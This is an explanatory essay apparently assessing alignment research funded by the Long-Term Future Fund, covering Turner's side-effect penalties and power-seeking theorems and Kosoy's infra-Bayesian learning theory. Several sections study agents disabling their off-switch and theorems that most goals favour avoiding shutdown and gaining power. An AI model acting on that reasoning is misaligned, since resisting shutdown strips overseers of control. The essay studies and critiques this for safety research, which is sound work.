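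In early 2019 Turner was in the third year of a computer science doctorate at Oregon State University and taught to support himself. In his application, which EA Funds quoted, he asked for one or more terms of funding so he could spend more time on alignment. He planned a thesis called "Limited Agent Foundations" about mild optimisation and corrigibility, two topics on MIRI's research agenda. A mild optimiser pursues its goal only up to a point. For example, one built to make paperclips would make a reasonable number and stop. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off, even when this prevents it from achieving its current goal.

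### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Turner proposed measuring an agent's side effects by what it could still achieve afterwards. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, while stirring the air in a room makes almost no goal harder.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this into a formula. The designers give the agent its main reward R and a list of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less later rewards count. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

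Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

New reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division turns the penalty into a fraction of the total the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and λ sets that fraction's weight. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 points on each after doing nothing. If breaking a vase cuts one of these to 4, the penalty is 6 out of 30, or 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.13 points, so it should break the vase only if that earns more than 0.13 points.

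The researchers picked the auxiliary goals at random, so the designers' real aim probably wasn't among them. They hoped that the ability to achieve one goal would tend to go with the ability to achieve others, so that an agent that kept its options open for random goals would usually keep them open for the right one too. The designers could then notice their mistake, correct the reward and send the agent back into a world it hadn't ruined. In the level the researchers studied most closely, five random goals were enough.

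Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoids the problem in the earlier example of the rescued patient. Once the agent has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that people are about to switch off could improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a formula that counted only losses would not penalise it for doing so.

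The one-step comparison has a gap, though. If the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now barely improves its prospects, so the penalty is small. In the researchers' example the penalty is 1 point, but it would be 250 points, at the discount rate they used, if the comparison were with actually being switched off. Their solution was to give the agent a model of the world, so that it could compare acting and then doing nothing with doing nothing for several steps.

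### Results in five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), on five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. In the first three, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet that was already on its way to someone.

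They also tested versions with one design choice changed, an agent with no penalty, and relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with look-ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without look-ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
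| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Three of the four altered versions failed the off-switch level, the one closest to corrigibility. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used their comparison and penalised gains as well as losses, so the better scores probably came from those two choices. The auxiliary goals helped in a different way, because the agent only has to learn a few of them, while relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states.

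The agent's behavior was also sensitive to λ. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve anything else, so finishing the task incurred the full penalty. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. An agent that does nothing avoids damage but is useless, so someone has to find a λ low enough that the agent finishes its task and high enough that it doesn't break things.

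The fund didn't pay for this paper, which came out shortly before Turner's first grant. The paper credits the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

### SafeLife

The grids had dozens of states at most. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test for side effects in *SafeLife 1.0*, and wrote that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner worked on this with his fund stipend. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas. Fragile green patterns grow nearby, and the reward does not depend on them.

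Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, measured side effects in SafeLife by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many to learn a random goal that gives each state its own reward. So the researchers let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal, without designing it to represent green cells or anything else.

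The next table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

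These are good results for a penalty with no information about what to protect. A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually earned none where new cells kept appearing. AUP only slightly penalizes changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate.

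These results call for caution, partly because the researchers adjusted their settings only on the easy building task, where AUP then did best. In a second experiment on that task with the same default settings, the AUP agent caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% in the first. The results seem to depend a good deal on which random levels the agent gets. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels, though AUP still came out ahead in a variation where every episode used a new level.

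More worryingly, one auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife but four or eight worked badly, whereas in the small grids more goals had meant fewer side effects, as the theory would suggest. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why more goals hurt in SafeLife, and they suspected that the penalty was accidentally helping the agent learn its main task. If nobody knows why a penalty works in a game, it's hard to predict how it would affect an agent clever enough to look for loopholes.

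The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent may face no penalty for harming a distant person whose fate doesn't affect its options. The 2020 paper lists distant effects as a problem for future work.

Other researchers still use the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This would partly address the complaint about λ, since designers would no longer have to guess a fixed value in advance.

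### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The off-switch level is one case of a more general question, whether most goals would give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued informally that they would, because staying on and controlling resources help with almost any goal. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought people who feared this were projecting human drives onto machines.

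Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The fund was one of several supporters of the paper, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS published in 2021. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to another, and assumes the agent always knows which state it is in. A goal assigns a reward to each state. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

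POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s for a given goal, and E averages over goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit, into an average per step.

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the idea with small worlds like this one. An agent can go left to state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction J. From J it must go on to B or C, where it also stays forever. Each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

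An agent that cares only about the long run wants the best of A, B and C. Each is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for two goals out of three. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with J and goes right half the time. For an agent in between, going left is worth A per step and going right is worth (1 − γ)J + γ·max(B, C). Since A is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is better equals the average value of going right. The average of J is 1/2 and the average of the better of B and C is 2/3, so the probability is 1/2 + γ/6. It rises from one half to two thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

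The same pattern holds for power. State A has a power of 1/2 because the agent can only get A's reward, while the junction has a power of 2/3 because the agent can choose the larger of two rewards. Going right is therefore power-seeking, and it's also the better choice for most goals.

The argument doesn't depend on random rewards. If A is the best end state for some goal, swapping the rewards of A and B, or of A and C, means the agent should go right. So of the six ways to assign any three different rewards to A, B and C, two favour going left and four favour going right. The theorems extend this swapping argument to larger worlds, including ones where actions have uncertain results. Whenever the options in one direction contain a copy of the options in the other, at least half of the rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set, leaving ties aside.

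Shutdown is the important case. If being switched off is a single end state and the agent could reach 99 others by staying on, being switched off is the best long-run outcome under only about one in a hundred rearrangements of the rewards. The same reasoning applies to dying in Pac-Man, whatever the score function, because a dead player stays at the "game over" screen while a living one can still reach thousands of other situations.

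The theorems don't imply that optimal agents always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the route to the lower-power state is optimal for two thirds of goals. They also acknowledge that they don't know when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others.

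### Objections to the theorems

Developers write a reward, watch what the agent does and change the reward if they don't like the behavior, so they don't pick goals at random. The swapping argument removes the need for independent random rewards, but it still counts every rearrangement equally, and most rearrangements are goals that no developer would choose. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge this, and add that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

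In his post, Turner compared the situation to a computer that usually explodes when someone types a random string. A thesis isn't a random string, but you'd still want to know what causes the explosions before typing yours on that computer. This is a fair argument for caution, but we can't use it to estimate how often a developer's honest mistake leads to power-seeking. For that, we'd need to count only the goals close to the intended one, and the theorems count all goals.

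Another problem is what counts as being "able" to do something. By the paper's definition, you have the power to win the lottery, because some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning ticket. The paper also offers a definition of power that depends on what the agent knows how to do. Under it, an agent that hasn't yet discovered its best options may gain more power by taking a route that has fewer options but whose options it can find.

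In a comment on Turner's post, John Wentworth called it excellent but thought a Markov decision process was the wrong model, because it treats the whole world as one indivisible state and so can't easily represent resources, or two agents competing for them. He suggested a model with parts, in which only a few nearby things affect anything far away. In a strategy game, for example, nearly everything can be rebuilt in the long run, so what matters is who controls the resources. Agents with different long-term goals would therefore compete for the same few things. The idea is close to Wentworth's own theory of abstraction, and Turner told him he was right.

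Philosophers have also examined the theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad considers how much we can learn from them and similar results about the chance that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. He is sceptical, as the title makes plain. Turner and his co-authors had already written that they hadn't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Turner's second thoughts about reward

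The most damaging objection is that the paper's proofs cover only agents that behave optimally, and training almost never produces such agents in realistic tasks.

In the small world with the junction, a trained agent can go the opposite way from an optimal one. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.9, B gives 1 and C gives nothing. A patient optimal agent goes right, to B. The usual training method makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. A network trained this way moves at random at first, so it gets 0.9 from going left to A and an average of 0.5 from going right to B or C. Training therefore pushes it left, and it may settle there before it learns that B is better. The proof still holds, because it is about optimal behaviour.

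By September 2021, Turner had begun to doubt the whole approach. He said on the AXRP podcast that maximising an objective seemed the wrong way to get the alignment properties people want from a very capable AI, partly because of the power-seeking theorems. In July 2022 he published a broader argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He pointed out that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that the trained network may not aim for reward, though researchers often talk as if training gives an agent that goal. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might simply pursue pizza. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

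Turner and his former supervisor Prasad Tadepalli also tried to repair the theorems. In Turner and Tadepalli (2022), they dropped the assumption that agents are optimal and considered many ways of making decisions, including choosing at random and learning from experience. They assumed instead that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many decision-makers are, and this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power across the possible settings. They applied this result to agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result is an improvement, although it still counts possible settings and doesn't predict which ones developers will choose.

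In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his original post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and warning that its unrealistic picture of reward could harm readers' intuitions. The post had drawn much bolder conclusions, including that avoiding shutdown would be useful for most goals in any such model of a real task that included a shutdown state.

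His argument about reward also drew criticism. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his post to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world for planning. The restriction was sensible, because the look-ahead agents in his own grid experiments did target reward, working out which actions would bring the most of it.

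### From theory to trained models

Turner gathered both lines of work in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He then moved to experiments, as can be seen from his later grants from the fund. In 2023 he and his collaborators changed how trained networks behaved, without retraining them, by adding numbers to their internal activity while they ran. This let them redirect a network that navigated mazes and alter the tone and topic of a language model's writing.

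After that, Turner joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. His more recent work aims to control what a network learns and where it stores it. For example, he helped develop a training method that confines selected knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can later delete it. His interest in limiting what an AI can do goes back to his 2019 proposal, but he can now test his ideas on real models within months.

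### Was it a good bet?

Turner's 2019 proposal has succeeded only in part. He had asked what equation would limit a paperclip maximiser to a few thousand paperclips, and AUP is a definite equation that anyone can run and criticise. It passed the off-switch test in a gridworld and reduced side effects in a game, but nobody has shown that it would restrain an agent capable of planning around it. He published much less on mild optimisation more generally. The theorems made a vague argument about power precise, which made its weak points easier to find, and Turner found several himself. Habryka doubted in 2019 that the research on side effects would help with the core problems of alignment, and so far it has not.

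He also thought Turner's way of working was worth supporting, and the evidence for that is much better. Turner completed the thesis, published at leading conferences, changed his mind in public and then learned to do a different kind of research. It is less clear how much of this the fund caused. Oregon State was already paying him to teach, CHAI also supported him, and he had designed AUP before he applied. The early grants mainly paid for time away from teaching, and he produced the theorems and the SafeLife experiments in the years when he had that time.

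## What came of the other grants for the theory of agents?

Among the fund's other theorists, Vanessa Kosoy has produced by far the most mathematics. She and her collaborators have worked out when a learner can do well in a world it can't fully describe, and in October 2026 they published a fast algorithm for one narrow version of that problem. Alex Flint and Alex Altair made two basic questions about agents more precise but didn't answer them. Adam Shimi moved into organisations and then into public advocacy, and Charlie Steiner has mostly written posts. It's unclear what became of Daniel Demski's project.

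### Why Kosoy thinks ordinary learning theory isn't enough

According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Kosoy had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the AI Alignment Forum by the time of her first grant. Her learning-theoretic agenda treats alignment largely as a problem in learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can do when it must learn about its surroundings from experience. Results in this field are usually about regret, the total reward a learner misses compared with some standard, such as always choosing the best action. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

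Most of these guarantees need the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines. She knows that the second pays out 60% of the time. She thinks the first pays out either 20% or 70% of the time, but it really pays out 50% of the time. She tries the first machine 100 times and wins 50. That result is about 800,000 times more likely at 70% than at 20%, so she becomes almost certain that the first machine pays out 70% of the time. She keeps playing it forever, winning 50% of the time instead of 60%, because more data only makes her more confident.

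The gambler could add more hypotheses, but an AI system in the real world can't add enough, because it can't hold a complete model of its surroundings. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) make this argument about any agent that operates in the physical world.

The problem is worse when there are other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not be in the class. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's hypotheses don't include her actual strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains the strategies that learn best against its members.

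Cole Wyeth, another of the fund's grantees, has worked on this problem. In 2023 the fund paid for him to do a doctorate at the University of Waterloo under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. About two thirds of the money was for tuition, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter and two co-authors published a construction of such a class. A computer can approximate its strategies ever more closely but may never compute them exactly. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge recent progress of this kind but still consider the problem open.

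A learner can also drop all assumptions about the world and try to match the best strategy on a fixed list, which is called agnostic learning. In the slot-machine setting, the learner's regret grows with the square root of the list's length, so a list a million times longer means a thousand times more regret.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism on the forum in August 2020, three months before the fund's first grant to her. A Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, which states what the agent knows and leaves the rest open. The basic version of such a set is called a credal set. The agent values an action by its average reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the action with the best worst case:

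v(x) = min E_P[r(x, y)], over all distributions P in h(x)

V = max v(x), over all actions x

Here x is an action, y is its outcome, r is the reward, and h(x) is the set of distributions that hypothesis h allows after x.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with two actions in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Action 1 succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always picks action 2, which guarantees it an average success rate of at least 0.4. If action 1 is actually better, the agent can miss out on up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round. An agent that settled on action 1 could miss out on up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

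In this example, a Bayesian who considered every probability in the two ranges equally likely would also pick action 2. The researchers acknowledge this. The Bayesian agents in their comparison were each certain of one extreme case, which made them easy to beat. The two approaches would disagree if action 1 ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 and action 2 from 0.4 to 0.7. The averages would be 0.6 and 0.55, so the Bayesian would pick action 1, but the worst cases would still be 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian would pick action 2. The Bayesian's choice would be right if the probabilities were spread evenly over the ranges, and wrong if someone who wanted the agent to fail were setting them.

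Planning for the worst case changes what counts as success. The regret over T rounds becomes

R_T = T · V* − E[total reward received]

where V* is the best guarantee available to someone who knows which hypothesis is true. This is an easier standard than the best choice in hindsight, which is partly why the theorems are possible. The obvious worry is that the agent will settle for its guarantee and waste good opportunities.

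Appel and Kosoy have a good answer. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "action 1 succeeds at least 30% of the time" and "action 1 succeeds at least 60% of the time". A learner with low regret under every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, so here it will average around 0.6 or better. But this works only if the stronger hypothesis is on the agent's list. In the first experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent had only one hypothesis, so it would keep choosing action 2 however often action 1 did better.

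The agent also needs a new way to learn from observations. The worst case may change after an observation, and an agent that doesn't account for this might abandon a plan it had good reasons to make. Infra-Bayesianism attaches a constant to each distribution in the set to prevent this. When an observation rules out a possible future, the agent adds the reward it expected from that future to the constant. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

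The same machinery can handle worlds that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the open box holds $1 and the closed one holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent that takes only the closed box gets $10α on average, while one that takes both gets $(11 − 10α). Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and their agent switched at that point. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

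### What Kosoy and her colleagues have proved

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the first strong result for this setting. A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees what happens, as with slot machines. For a large class of bandits that use sets of probability distributions in place of single ones, she found a learner whose regret grows like √T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

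Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a much wider range of problems, including ones where the agent takes several steps in a row. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict fairly well how a plate will move, so it uses one distribution for the plate. It can't predict people as well, especially if they react to what it did yesterday, so it uses a set of distributions for them. The theory shows which classes of hypotheses are learnable at a reasonable rate, although the upper and lower limits on regret don't match exactly. For worlds with a limited number of states, their paper improved the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. The Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues, published it.

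The same idea works for prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner give several answers at once. The prediction is correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis doesn't rule out any of the others. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest possible number of mistakes after N rounds always either stays constant, grows like √N or grows like N. In the last case, the learner keeps making mistakes at a steady rate.

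These papers left out computing time, so a learner with an excellent guarantee could still need longer than the age of the universe to choose its next action. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak studied computing time for problems where the possible actions form a ball, the possible outcomes form another, and linear equations connect the action to the average outcome.

Their learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of action and average outcome that it has reason to treat as possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is optimistic. It then either gets about the reward it expected or sees an outcome outside the ellipsoid and enlarges the ellipsoid to fit. Each enlargement is big enough that the number needed grows only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T.

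In a simple version, the learner plays each chosen action for a block of n rounds, because a single outcome is too noisy to learn from. It loses up to n in each of the few blocks that end in a surprise, and about 1/√n per round in the others. The total regret is about n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T to the power 2/3, and the regret is then of the same order. In a better version, the learner tracks the running average and drops an action as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. This cuts the regret to about √T, or roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

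Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the weaker bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement when they gave it their notes.

They also found that small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of all the probability distributions over a finite list) or if the actions form a polytope (a region with flat sides, like those that a budget and a deadline would create). Most practical problems have constraints like these. In both cases, even someone who already knows the true hypothesis can't find the best action quickly. In another case, choosing the best action is easy but learning is hard. NP-hardness is about the worst instances, so decent approximations may exist for typical ones. Still, Kosoy and Pathak call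 their solvable case the boundary of what is tractable.

### Predicting sequences without infinite computing power

Kosoy's other 2026 project is about prediction. Solomonoff induction is the theoretical ideal for predicting a sequence when you know nothing about where it came from. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, which no computer can do. Kosoy replaces programs with simpler kinds of description that a computer can search for.

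The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110, is an example of the kind of pattern she has in mind. The symbol at each position, counting from zero, is 0 if the position written in binary has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two ones, so its symbol is 0. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but a machine with only two internal states can generate it.

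*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient predictor for sequences built by repeatedly joining shorter pieces. On sequences like Thue–Morse, the number of mistakes it makes grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the length, so for a million symbols it is at most about 400 times some constant. The method uses LZ77, a compression technique from the 1970s, and Kosoy says she was somewhat surprised to find no earlier work using it for prediction.

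*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) covers sequences made by interleaving pieces, like shuffling two packs of cards together. Its most general predictor runs in a reasonable time, but Kosoy couldn't find a useful limit on how much memory it needs. In *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026), she restricts the kinds of interleaving and gets a predictor that is fast and needs little memory. She doesn't know whether this loss of generality is unavoidable.

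These papers are framed as work on prediction, and their introductions don't mention alignment. They probably connect to alignment because a theory of capable agents needs a version of "prefer simple explanations" that an agent could use in practice.

### What is missing before the theory applies to a real system

Aryal and colleagues say they built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The team was fourteen participants in SPAR, a mentored research programme, and their mentor, Paul Rapoport. In their most informative test, an agent chooses between two actions, which succeed 30% and 70% of the time. In a "risky" world, the 70% action also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, which may be wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

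| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right expectations and far better than one with the wrong ones. But its caution hurt its performance when most worlds were safe. The two actions differ by 0.4 per round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent picked the worse action about 99 times. An agent that avoids an action never learns that it was harmless. Someone deploying an AI system would have to decide how much performance to give up for this protection, and a competitor might decide differently.

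The agent handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Real AI systems are neural networks with billions of parameters, and Kosoy writes that the theory of why deep learning generalises is in its infancy. None of her guarantees covers a network trained in the usual way, so a developer who wanted to use them would have to build a different kind of system or wait for a theory that connects them to such networks.

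Someone also has to supply the hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism requires much less than realizability, since the hypotheses can be partial descriptions, but at least one of them still has to be true. Writing a list that meets this condition seems manageable for a robot in a kitchen, but nobody knows how to do it for an AI system that can do most intellectual work.

The bandit papers also give the learner its reward function from the start, so they don't address how an AI system would find out what people want. In 2022, Kosoy sketched an answer, an AI that would identify its user by working out which agents could have prevented it from running, infer that person's goals from their behaviour, and then pursue those goals. It is still a proposal, and the papers on tractable learning are very far from it.

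But other people have started to write the kind of explanation that Habryka was still looking for in 2023. Brittany Gelb published two introductions on the forum in 2025, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, published a short one on the underlying idea of imprecise beliefs in July 2026. Kosoy now works at the Technion's mathematics faculty in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Appel and Pathak also work. The British agency and Coefficient Giving paid for the October 2026 paper.

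### Flint on optimisation and knowledge

Flint's best-known contribution, the 2020 post "The Ground of Optimization", came before his grant. In it he asked what distinguishes a process that optimises from one that doesn't. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The definition starts with the whole system, whereas most accounts start with an agent that has a goal. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl meets the definition, and so does a person building a house, because the house still gets finished if you take away some bricks. A row of falling dominoes doesn't, because taking one away stops the rest.

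This definition doesn't require a boundary between the agent and its environment, which makes it useful for machines that are part of the world they act on. But it also includes the ball, which nobody would call an agent, so a developer can't use it to decide which optimising systems to worry about. Someone also still has to choose the target states.

In 2021 Flint tried to do the same for knowledge. A good definition could help developers tell whether an AI system has learned something that its behaviour doesn't show. His series of posts considered several plausible definitions and rejected each. For example, knowledge can't just be shared information in the statistical sense, because a stone lying in the sun carries some information about everything that has cast a shadow on it. It also can't be whatever leads to effective action, because a surveyor who maps a coast and drowns on the way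 home had knowledge that never affected anything.

The series ended without a definition that held up. Most of it appeared before or around the time the fund approved his $80,000 grant, so it is hard to say what the grant produced.

### Altair and the agent structure problem

An agent in the everyday sense has a model of the world, a goal, and some process for finding actions that lead to the goal. The agent structure problem is whether anything that behaves like an agent must contain these parts. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, posed the question, and Wentworth made it more concrete in 2022. The question matters for safety because developers can observe behaviour much more easily than structure. If good behaviour across many situations implied a separate goal inside the system, interpretability researchers would know there was one to find.

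Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has a model, goals or planning, because a big enough table can imitate any agent. For a task with 20 steps and 10 possible observations at each step, a table listing the right response to every possible history would need more than 10²⁰ entries. No physical computer could store a table like that for a realistic task, but an agent that plans could do the same job with a short program. So any theorem that infers this structure from good behaviour also has to limit the size of the system.

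Altair led a small team on this at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2024. A year earlier, the fund had given him $8,000 for a framework for optimisation. His write-up proposes stating the theorem in terms of a set of environments, a set of possible programs, a measure of how well each program does across the environments, and a measure of how agent-like its structure is. The theorem would be that any program that is short enough and does well enough must score highly on structure.

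The team didn't prove this, and Altair wrote that the programme was too short for it. The last measure is the hardest part, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of what a world model or a planner looks like inside a program. The size limit also excludes only the enormous table. A medium-sized collection of rules of thumb might do nearly as well as a planner, and many animals seem to manage with something like that.

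Related theorems from elsewhere provide partial results. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is much weaker than their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. For a heater that has to keep a room at 20 degrees, it shows only that the simplest ideal heater responds to each outdoor temperature in one fixed way. If a single setting worked in all weather, a heater stuck on that setting would also count as a "model". In 2021 Wentworth published a stronger version, in which the regulator has to store what it observes before it learns which goal it will face. A regulator with no spare memory must then store the equivalent of a proper probabilistic model.

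The strongest result so far is in "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with many steps, anyone can recover a model of its environment from its choices. Suppose pulling a lever works 70% of the time. We ask the agent to choose between aiming for "at most k successes in 10 pulls" and "more than k successes", raising k until its choice changes. A competent agent switches when k reaches 7, because 7 or fewer successes is more likely than not, while 6 or fewer isn't. We can therefore infer from its choices that the lever works about 70% of the time.

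This theorem makes progress on the question behind Altair's grant by showing that the agent's choices contain a model of the world. It doesn't show that the model is in any particular part of the agent where a researcher could find it, or that the agent has a separate goal.

Altair has since started Dovetail, a small research group for agent foundations. The fund paid Alfred Harwood in 2023 to work on decision theory. He was on the 2024 team and later published a generalisation of Conant and Ashby's theorem with the group.

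### Shimi, Steiner and Demski

The Long-Term Future Fund described its 2021 grant to Shimi as help in moving from theoretical computer science into AI research. He made that move quickly, joining Conjecture, a London AI safety company, in 2022. There he ran Refine, a short programme for people with new ideas in conceptual alignment. In 2024 he co-wrote "The Compendium", a long public argument that advanced AI threatens human survival.

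The research on goal-directedness was less successful. Shimi's main publication on it was the literature review that Gleave admired, which he wrote with two co-authors before the grant. It sorts people's intuitions about what "goal-directed" means, such as the idea that a goal should help you predict what a system will do. Shimi didn't produce a formal definition that others adopted, as Gleave had expected, and his posts turned increasingly to how alignment researchers should work. Matt MacDermott, another of the fund's grantees, came closer to a formal account. In 2024 he and three colleagues published a measure of goal-directedness based on how well you can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal.

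Steiner worked on value learning, which has a well-known obstacle. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be unable to. The purchases are the same either way, so an AI system that observes them can't work out what the person values without first assuming something about how people fail to act on their values. In a series of posts in 2021, Steiner argued that it is a mistake to describe the problem as an AI system optimising an imperfect measure of our true values, as researchers often do. He doubted that people have one true set of values, and looked for ways to judge an AI system's picture of our values without assuming one.

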